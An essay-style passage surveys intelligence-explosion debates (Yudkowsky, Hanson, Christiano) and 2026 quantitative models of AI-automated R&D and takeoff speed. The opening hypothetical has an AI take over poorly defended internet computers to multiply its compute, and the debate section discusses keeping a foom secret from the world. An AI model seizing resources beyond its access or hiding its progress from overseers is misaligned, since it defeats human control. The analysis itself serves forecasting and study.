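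He also expected sudden jumps in the resources available to an AI. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors is improving so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents more, and ends up with 10,000 times the computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times as fast, the changes will take five years instead of fifty. Every later improvement also applies to the whole enlarged system, which could push a self-improvement loop that was dying out above the threshold for sustaining itself.

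### Hanson: thousands of small insights

Hanson opened with a fictional company, UberTool. It owns a set of tools that are useful for improving one another, and it plans to keep the improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who proposed in 1962 that his team use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had recognized earlier than almost anyone how powerful computers could be, and he had a skilled team using its own tools to improve them. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding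 and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools require a few key insights and thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson argues that in an economy, dozens of things speed each other up all the time, yet the overall result is steady exponential growth with rare jumps. A model in which just two of them accelerate each other, without diminishing returns, can produce a curve that goes to infinity. For a real foom, the feedback loop would have to be much stronger than everything slowing it down.

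Hanson distinguished an AI system's architecture, its basic design, from its content, the many small, separate features and pieces of knowledge it accumulates. If content matters most, and developers share standards and copy each other, the AI industry could grow very quickly without any one project pulling far ahead. A runaway project would need many powerful insights about architecture in close succession. Twenty insights that each doubled the system's power would multiply it by about a million, which Hanson considered far too little. He guessed that going from insignificance to world domination would take growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, a factor of 1 followed by twenty zeros. Yudkowsky thought that, after some years of work to reach the threshold, growth of two to six orders of magnitude would be enough for the AI to develop advanced nanotechnology and go on from there.

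Farming and industry support Hanson's expectation that gains spread. Early life seems to have eliminated every rival form, but the first farmers and the first industrialists did not leave everyone else nearly as far behind. Hanson attributes the difference mainly to information leaking more easily, partly through shared standards. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's later description of the scenario he doubts, in which a small team with resources that are tiny on a global scale finds one big innovation in AI architecture.

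### The premises each side rejected

Yudkowsky rejected the comparison with farming and industry. In his account, farming mattered because it led to trade and debt records, and so to writing, and because its surpluses let some people specialise. Human brains stayed the same throughout, and Engelbart's tools did not change his team's brains either. Growth figures from such periods therefore describe what a fixed kind of mind can do, and he saw no reason for them to hold once the mind itself improves.

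Hanson rejected Yudkowsky's premise that a few deep insights into architecture could outweigh accumulated content, and he distrusted the reasoning behind it. He argued that economists had spent decades testing their concepts of growth against data, while Yudkowsky was applying new concepts to an event nobody had seen. Hanson thought people should test ideas on familiar cases before applying them to remote ones.

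This rule has a drawback, which became clear when they discussed faster researchers. Hanson had modelled machine workers as a growing supply of labour. Yudkowsky objected that having a hundred times as many scientists is not the same as having scientists who think a hundred times as fast. He argued that new hardware could provide either, so its benefit must be at least as large as that of a hundred times more working time. Hanson granted that a model could reasonably treat researchers' speed separately from their number, but he did not say how this would affect his conclusions.

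Yudkowsky and Hanson debated again in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The question was whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Neither side won, and the main change was that the total vote for the two sides fell from 85 to 65.

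Yudkowsky also argued that humans would lose their place in the economy even if no single project pulled ahead. If a whole economy of AIs took off together, trading improvements freely, human brains could not install those improvements, and people would become slow, unreliable partners with whom nobody needed to trade. Hanson answered that the AIs would rely on property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would be reluctant to weaken those rights by robbing or killing humans. His answer depends a great deal on these institutions surviving while the economy doubles every month.

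By 2019 Hanson opposed putting much effort into the problem yet. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that people would know more later, and that resources spent on it now could be used elsewhere. This is sound advice if the warning period is long, but the debate is partly about how long it would be.

### Go, and Christiano's continuous takeoff

Computer Go gave Yudkowsky new evidence. For decades no program had come close to beating a professional. Then, in about two years, programs from the AI company DeepMind became so much better than the best humans that humans could no longer compete. One version reached that level after three days of playing against itself. DeepMind's researchers, not the programs themselves, had improved and simplified the architecture, so Yudkowsky concluded that jumps resembling foom can happen without recursive self-improvement.

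Christiano replied that Go was not a competitive industry. Few people stood to make money from a slightly better Go program, so a well-funded team could find large improvements that nobody had looked for. Where many companies compete for large profits, somebody has usually taken the smaller steps already. However, companies may be competing to build a shallow kind of intelligence they can sell immediately, while leaving a deeper kind almost unexplored because it earns little until it is finished. In that case, a jump like the one in Go could still occur. But most research lacks Go's fixed rules and clear winner, which make it unusually effective for a program to practice against itself.

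*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats the 2008 debate as a prelude to the one between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Christiano accepts much more of Yudkowsky's picture than Hanson does. He expects AI to automate research and progress to accelerate sharply, but without a sudden break. He argues that before anyone has an AI that can transform the world, someone will have a slightly worse one, and people will already be using it widely because so much money is at stake.

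In 2018 he made this testable by defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 5% if the economy doubles every fifteen years, and growth of 100% a year might follow soon after. Governments would notice the earlier doubling, but they would have at most a few years to act.

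### The debate on the evidence of 2026

AI development in late 2026 looks more like the world Hanson described. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. Most of these systems are large neural networks of the same general design, so the barrier to sharing that Yudkowsky described has largely gone. The obscure team in his scenario also looks less plausible now, because a small team could not buy enough chips to train a leading model without anyone noticing.

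Hanson's more specific predictions have done badly too. He expected emulations to come first, and they did not. He called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, and he admired Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts. Pretraining is much closer to the method he dismissed than to Cyc. But he also insisted that an AI would have to inherit a great deal of what people already know, and models trained on most of the internet's text have done that. Yudkowsky wanted nothing to do with neural networks in 2008, and he has since acknowledged that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than his view had implied. He was right about generality, though. He doubted that anyone could build an AI that could do a biologist's research but could not learn many other jobs, and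 today's leading models do mathematics, programming and much else with a single network.

Close competition today is weaker evidence about what happens after the threshold. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to speed up progress tenfold. By the time a rival reaches the same point, the leader has made as much progress as would have taken five years at the old pace. If the AI only doubles the pace, the leader has made one year's worth, which a rival might still make up by copying. METR's measurement of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic is evidence about which case is closer to reality.

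Copying also requires rivals to know what the leader has done. Companies now use their strongest models internally before releasing them. This is the part of the present situation that best fits Yudkowsky's view, though several companies do it and none has visibly pulled far ahead of the others. In 2008 Hanson said that if a foom took two years and the AI became visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

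## The 2026 calculation of a software-only intelligence explosion

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond, and his readers objected that the interest rate could be anything. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues tried to estimate that rate. They assume that AI can do all of AI R&D and that the stock of chips stays fixed, then ask whether better software alone would make progress accelerate. Using their central figures, they find that it would, and that after about a year and a half AI progress would be ten times as fast as today.

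AI cannot do all of AI R&D yet. Anthropic reports that AI completed 1% of the company's R&D work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. Chan and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that trend continued, AI could handle research projects lasting several months by mid-2028, though they call the extrapolation tentative.

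### An automated workforce of millions

Language models read and write in tokens, short pieces of text that are often parts of words. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. To convert tokens into researchers, they use a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day:

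10^13 tokens a day / (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

That is 20 million, while the leading AI companies employ thousands. A day's research might take ten times as many tokens or a tenth as many, so the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and that none of this computing power goes to customers. If it cost a hundred times as much to run, OpenAI could still have 200,000 automated researchers. It is harder to say how much they would achieve, because many would duplicate each other's work and some discoveries have to come in sequence. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they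 would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

Chan and colleagues start their growth calculation from the present pace of progress. They leave out the 20 million and any jump in speed that this new workforce would bring on its first day, which makes the calculation conservative in that one respect.

### The growth equation

The calculation uses an equation that economists developed to describe how research produces new technology:

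dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of the software. In practice this means efficiency, so if A doubles, the same result takes half as much compute.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- E is the amount of effective research labor, from people or AI.
- λ (lambda) describes how much extra labor helps. If λ is 1, twice the labor produces progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it produces progress only 1.4 times as fast.
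- β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas are to find as software improves. If β is 0, they get no harder. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve.

While people do the research, E depends on how many of them a company hires. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A. The number of copies that the same chips can run rises in proportion to efficiency, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the equation gives

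dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β. Chan and colleagues write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. Each doubling of software quality doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but also makes ideas harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. The condition compares what Bostrom calls optimization power and recalcitrance, using an exponent for each that researchers can try to measure.

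The step E = kA is harder to justify if A means training efficiency. More efficient training produces a more capable model, but nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in capability is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that this number rises in proportion to A, and admit that the assumption is questionable.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

For the worked example, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Because the exponents differ by 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

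The first doubling takes 4.5 months. That is the current pace of software progress according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, and it amounts to a little over sixfold a year. For the growth rate to increase tenfold, A has to double log2(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings and add up their lengths:

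4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The loop slows down if r is below 1. For example, if λ is only 0.70 and everything else stays the same, r is 0.69 and each doubling takes 24% longer than the one before. The table compares the two cases with one in which r is exactly 1.

| Doublings of software quality | Total improvement | Months if r = 1.39 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.69 |
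|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 8× | 10.5 | 13.5 | 17 |
| 5 | 32× | 14 | 22.5 | 36 |
| 7 | 128× | 16 | 31.5 | 66 |
| 9 | 512× | 17 | 40.5 | 111 |

In the last column, software keeps improving, but the ninth doubling takes about two years, compared with about two weeks when r is 1.39. At 1.39, the formula gives infinite software quality after about 19 months, which physical limits rule out. Chan and colleagues accept that r must fall below 1 at some point, but nobody knows how much software would improve before then.

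The 17-month figure is sensitive to the initial pace of software progress. It would rise to about 29 months under an older estimate that software efficiency triples each year, and fall to about 14 months under a newer estimate that it increases tenfold each year.

The timings are also sensitive to λ, and the example's value of 1.40 looks doubtful. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although researchers usually get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic and hope that r, the ratio of λ to β, is more reliable than either exponent. But r only determines whether progress accelerates, and the timing depends on the difference between λ and β. If both exponents were half as large, r would still be 1.39, but the tenfold pace would arrive after about 32 months.

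### The evidence for r

Ho and Whitfill estimated r by comparing past research effort with past progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of papers published in each field every year as a stand-in for the number of researchers. They measured progress using existing estimates of how quickly algorithms had become more efficient. These estimates gave only one average rate per field, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume steady progress.

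The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so the data for those fields are also compatible with an r below 1, which would mean the loop fades.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, based on OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled. They guess that compute accounts for about two thirds of research input. Dividing the growth in output by the growth in inputs, with all rates as natural logarithms, gives

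r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

So the choice of method is enough to move r from one side of the threshold to the other.

Both methods miss research that spills over from elsewhere. A count of language papers leaves out the computer vision work that inspired a technique used in the Transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models. Company figures leave out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than research inside companies, so including it would lower the estimated growth in inputs and raise the estimate of r.

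The estimates of r are probably too high for another reason. Some algorithmic improvements help a great deal in large training runs but hardly at all in small ones. Companies were enlarging their training runs throughout the period the estimates cover, so part of the measured software progress may have come from growth in compute, which would be absent in a software-only explosion.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson, one of Chan's co-authors, accepts this but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies compare each new model with the last one, so compute has not had time to grow much in between. In an example with invented numbers, a company triples its compute in a year and finds its new algorithms about 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones. Testing both at the old scale would have shown a gain of 2.5 times.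 Since r depends on the logarithm of the gain, a correction of that size would reduce r from 1.39 to about 1.06, which does not seem small. The published estimates behind r also cover many years, over which training runs grew far more than threefold.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a better reply. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. An AI with a fixed stock of chips would have a reason to look for different algorithms.

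Chan and colleagues also list reasons why estimates of r could be too low. Most estimates consider only pretraining and ignore improvements in post-training or in the tools that models use. Counting researchers may understate the value of ability, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

A more basic weakness of all these estimates is that economists have tested the equation on research that grows by a few percent a year, while Chan and colleagues apply it to a workforce that could grow a hundredfold in months or a few years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much. The evidence makes an r above 1 plausible for language models, but it does not support a particular number of months.

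### Diminishing returns and compute for experiments

Chan and colleagues discuss several frictions that could stop the loop. One is diminishing returns, which the equation already includes as β. In fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, researchers have needed more and more labor to sustain the same rate of progress. An automated workforce might still grow faster than the problems get harder, and r measures whether it would.

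The equation leaves out the compute that experiments use. If the number of chips is fixed, 20 million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labor can replace compute, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones, and the condition for an explosion is still r > 1. If σ is below 1, extra researchers achieve less and less, and an explosion would require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. But then human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, so Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible.

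The researchers collected figures on wages, staff and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies bought a lot more of it per employee, which suggests that compute can replace labor. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis, this time assuming that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the biggest current models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computation got cheaper. On this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding large experiments produces no extra progress.

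Neither number deserves much weight. The data consist of 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate near zero badly wrong. When they calculated the price of compute in another way, the estimate of 2.58 fell below 1, to 0.89.

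The result of the calculation depends on how large experiments need to be. Josephson (2025) reports in *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and confirm. But Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones. A large automated workforce might get better at this.

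If σ equals 1, between these two cases, more labor always helps, but less than it would if compute grew too. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute is two thirds of research input, r falls to a third of its value. Their range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.63, which puts all three fields below the threshold. In the worked example, each doubling would then take about 46% longer than the last. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which labor has a weight of 0.55. With that weight, the range becomes 0.66 to 1.05, so language models would still be just above the threshold.

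Even if compute eventually stops the self-improvement loop, software could improve a great deal first. In Davidson's earlier essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a σ of about 0.83 means that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers could speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That would still fit two and a half years of progress into a month, which is easily an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense. The maximum speedup falls quickly as σ falls. If labor and compute start with equal weight, progress can at most double in speed when σ is 0.5.

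AI companies could settle much of this by experiment. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much each discovers. Such tests would be expensive, and only the few organizations that can train the largest models could run them at that scale.

### Data, human work and long training runs

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect internet text to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested how much data has mattered so far. They took a published model-building recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

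If most software progress comes from better data, better algorithms alone may not be enough for an intelligence explosion. But Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, about ten million times fewer than a run of 10^26. Designs that help mainly at large scale would show little benefit in such small tests. AI can also improve data, by filtering text or writing problems with checkable answers. This works well for AI research, where an agent can change some code and see whether the model trains faster, but in biology the agent may have to wait for laboratory results.

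Cunningham and colleagues therefore think it more likely that AI will accelerate in a narrow range of abilities first. It might improve quickly at software and mathematics but slowly at messier kinds of work. A narrow acceleration could still be dangerous, for example in computer security, but it would fall short of superintelligence.

Tasks that AI cannot do are another obstacle. If the cost of training comes equally from two parts of a program and AI can improve only one, making that part a hundred times as efficient would cut the total cost by slightly less than half. Cunningham and colleagues call such a gain a growth spurt, because it ends once the unimproved part accounts for nearly all of the remaining cost.

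They also cite a test by METR, an organization that assesses the risks of advanced AI, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human researchers kept producing gains for much longer.

The reply is that people must do fewer and fewer of the tasks. Chan and colleagues point to an economic model by Davidson, Basil Halperin and others in which fast enough automation overcomes such bottlenecks. However, that model includes automated research on hardware as well as software, so it only indirectly supports an explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

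Training time could still slow progress. In the worked example, the third doubling takes about 2.6 months, which is less than a three-month training run. At the tenfold pace, two and a half years' worth of progress would occur during a run of that length. Daniel Eth and Davidson replied in a 2025 report for the research organization Forethought that better algorithms make experiments and training runs more efficient, so developers could gradually shorten them. But a company that uses a tenfold gain in efficiency to finish training in a tenth of the time gets an equally good model sooner and gives up the better model it could have trained in three months.

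### Why the loop does not yet sustain itself

Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen after full automation, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to produce a self-sustaining acceleration when people still do much of the work. The acceleration is self-sustaining if AI keeps speeding up AI progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labor or training compute. Chan and colleagues rely on this analysis when they judge that present gains are below the level needed for an intelligence explosion.

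The loop has three links. Better models increase research effort, more research effort makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of each link and multiply the three estimates. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates.

The calculation assumes that doubling research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. It measures models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must make the model useful enough to double research effort again, which is about 15% more effort per point.

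Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual figure from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by a little under 50%, and the loop needs more people or chips to keep going. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

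The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from engineers' own impressions. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa uses the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce to argue that the true gain is more than twofold. A twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. Total research effort also grows by less than the engineers' speedup, because experiments need compute as well.

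But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

The threshold is also uncertain. The assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 study, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of tenfold a year. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, below the estimated 9%. Research effort has probably grown faster recently too, which would raise the threshold again. "Not yet" is the best reading of the numbers, but the margin is thin.

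A recent statement from Anthropic supports the view that software progress has been fast. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had usually guessed more.

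If most of the improvement in models has come from better algorithms, a fixed limit on the size of training runs would not stop models from improving. But the algorithms might not keep improving if the stock of chips were fixed too. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, and the stock of chips available for experiments has been growing quickly. Kaplan himself still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

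Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two contributors to the economists' paper, write in a note of the same title that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Better estimates would require knowing how AI companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI models. The companies have published almost nothing about how much they spend on running models for research.

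## Ord's 2026 analysis of how fast the loop could run

In Chan and colleagues' worked example, software becomes infinitely good after about 19 months, though they accept that physical limits would intervene before then. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues that the equation could fail much earlier, because in it every improvement starts helping with the next one immediately. In practice, somebody has to train, test and deploy the new model first. Ord calls the time one trip round the loop takes the generation time, and he shows that growth cannot reach infinity unless this time shrinks towards zero.

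### The smooth equation

Ord begins with the standard equation for a self-improvement loop:

Ȧ = kA^r

A is the AI's capability, k is a constant, and Ȧ is another way of writing dA/dt, the speed at which capability rises. The exponent r determines the shape of the curve:

- If r is 0, capability rises in a straight line.
- If r is between 0 and 1, capability rises faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential. With r at ½, it grows with the square of time.
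- If r is 1, growth is exponential.
- If r is above 1, capability goes to infinity at a definite date. Ord calls this singular growth, and the date a singularity. The word has no mystical meaning here. The curve simply becomes vertical.

The letter r is confusing because Chan and colleagues use it for the returns to research effort, λ/β, while Ord's exponent is 1 + λ − β. Both numbers pass 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ elsewhere. Both are about 1.39 in the worked example, but halving λ and β would lower only Ord's exponent, to about 1.2.

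With this equation, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity, but Ord shows that this is not true of every equation. When the exponent is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so the doubling times form a series like 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which has a finite total. If instead Ȧ = A log A, the doubling times shrink roughly as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, …, and their sum grows without limit. Capability then grows as an exponential of an exponential but is finite on every date.

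The roboticist Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that a small change to a growth equation can determine whether it produces a singularity. His equation with x(1 + log x) on the right-hand side gives double-exponential growth but no singularity. Squaring the logarithmic factor produces a singularity, and so does raising it to the power of 1.01, though the singularity then arrives a hundred times later.

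Ord can imagine A log A describing real research. If A is the number of automated researchers, each might become slightly more productive as their number grows, because they learn from each other's work. But he concedes that duplicated effort, or ideas getting harder to find, could easily push growth out of this narrow range. He would treat the A log A case as a footnote if AI really did improve smoothly.

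### Improvement in steps

Ord compares the AI self-improvement loop to a microphone picking up its own sound from a speaker 30 metres away. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, short enough for a smooth curve to describe the rise well. A smooth curve would work less well if each step lasted months.

In Bostrom's case of rising effort and falling recalcitrance, intelligence A grows according to dA/dt = A² and goes from 1 to infinity in a year. If a new system instead arrives only every three months, and work during each quarter proceeds at the speed the current system allows, each quarter adds A²/4 to intelligence.

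| Months elapsed | Smooth improvement | New system every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.64 |
| 9 | 4 | 2.31 |
| 12 | no finite value | 3.65 |
| 18 | – | 19 |
| 21 | – | 111 |
| 24 | – | 3,202 |
| 27 | – | about 2.6 million |

When the smooth curve reaches infinity, the stepwise one has not yet quadrupled. It then grows faster than any exponential, because each system multiplies A by a larger factor than the one before. But it never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of quarters pass before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Ord shows that this is true of every loop with a fixed generation time, however quickly the gains grow.

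A minimum generation time does not set a minimum doubling time, though the two are easy to confuse. Between months 24 and 27, A rises about 800-fold, doubling about every nine days on average, even though the loop still takes three months.

Ord then lets the length of the loop vary. If T_n is the time the nth cycle takes and ΔA_n is the amount it adds to capability, his theorem is:

A(t) has a singularity if and only if ΣT_n is finite and ΣΔA_n is infinite.

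For capability to grow without limit in a finite time, infinitely many cycles must fit into that time, and their gains must add up without limit. If the cycle lengths have an infinite sum, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date, however large the gains are. If the gains have a finite sum, capability has a ceiling no matter how many cycles there are.

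Ord uses two loops to show how sharp the division is. In the first, the nth cycle takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. This loop has no singularity, because its cycle lengths do not shrink quite fast enough. In the second, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A, yet this loop does have a singularity.

Whether a loop has a singularity may matter little to people living through it. Suppose that A starts at 1 and the first cycle takes three months. The loop with no singularity produces a number 620 digits long in a little over six months, while the other takes about 25 years to reach its singularity. The theorem establishes whether growth goes to infinity, but it is almost no help in judging how dangerous growth is before that.

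### Solomonoff's four years

The best-known loop with a shrinking generation time is the speed explosion that Chalmers describes, in which faster computers design their successors sooner. It goes back to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, and Ord retells it with the same doubling times:

2 years + 1 year + ½ year + ¼ year + … = 4 years

Both of Ord's conditions hold, so the speed goes to infinity after four years. But the tenth doubling would have to take about 34 hours, the twentieth two minutes and the thirtieth roughly a tenth of a second. No factory could build a new generation of computers in two minutes, so the doubling times have to stop shrinking long before the fourth year ends.

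In his own, more elaborate calculation, Solomonoff assumed that the price of computing halves every four years while people do the research, and every two years once AI has doubled the size of the research community. The time to the "infinity point" then depends on how much people spend on AI. It is about 4.5, 11 or 21.5 years for three spending levels spaced a factor of ten apart.

He called infinity "a bit high", but he thought a hundredfold larger research community very likely within the 11 years of his middle case. He compared the effect to everything from relativity to lasers and large computers reaching people in a single year. The weak point he identified was that computing had kept getting cheaper only because radically new technologies, such as the transistor, replaced old ones.

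Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, later tried weaker assumptions about how knowledge speeds up computers. If computers produce the knowledge, growth is only exponential when computing power rises in proportion to accumulated knowledge, but it reaches a singularity when computing power rises with the square of knowledge. Like Solomonoff, he used smooth equations that leave out delays such as the time needed to build a factory.

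### How short real loops could get

Ord considers generation times ranging from decades to seconds. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* likewise gives chip production the longest delay of any AI feedback loop, because it requires building factories.

Buying more of the existing chips is quicker, but they need a data centre to run in. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a very large one takes one to three years to build. The exceptionally fast Colossus site took 122 days. Better planning and robots might shorten construction a good deal, but a loop that includes pouring concrete and connecting a power supply seems unlikely to shrink to days.

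A new pretraining run takes less time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that it took about three months for a leading model, at a time when companies released such models one to two years apart. The run is only part of the cycle, because developers first experiment at several scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release, as Denain and Wu (2026) describe in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

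The three months are partly the developer's choice. Epoch AI's *The longest training run* argues that a developer who starts later can use more compute, so beyond a certain run length it is better to wait. The longest worthwhile run is one divided by the growth rate of training compute, or about nine months at the rate Epoch AI used. At ten times that rate, it would be about four weeks. Faster progress therefore gives developers a reason to shorten their runs.

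More chips do not shorten a training run indefinitely, though. Each adjustment to the weights starts from the result of the previous one, so part of the work has to happen in order. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that one Microsoft site could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month, while the original took 90 to 100 days. Lee is counting runs that happen side by side, so the figure does not mean that a single run could finish in about 31 hours, which is a month divided by 23.

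Forethought's note on retraining estimates how much acceleration is delayed when better algorithms are used to shorten training runs instead of to improve models. If software has to double five times before progress doubles in speed, halving the training time as well requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer. This holds if companies shorten their runs gradually.

If full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs still last 100 days, retraining causes a much longer delay. In one of the note's spreadsheet examples, software goes to infinity in 5 months without retraining and in 16 months with it. Starting with 30-day runs reduces the 16 months to 10. Software still reaches infinity in these examples because the spreadsheet sets no minimum length for training. A minimum would make the last stretch slower than the spreadsheet shows.

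Further post-training skips the pretraining run, so each cycle of this loop could plausibly shorten to weeks or days. The minimum time depends partly on how long the training tasks take. When a model learns from finished work, developers must wait three days to reward it for a three-day research project, although faster models would finish sooner.

Changing the software around a model is quicker still. An agent can rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds, though testing whether the change helped may take hours. Ord doubts that this loop could go far by itself, because better software can get only so much out of an unchanged model.

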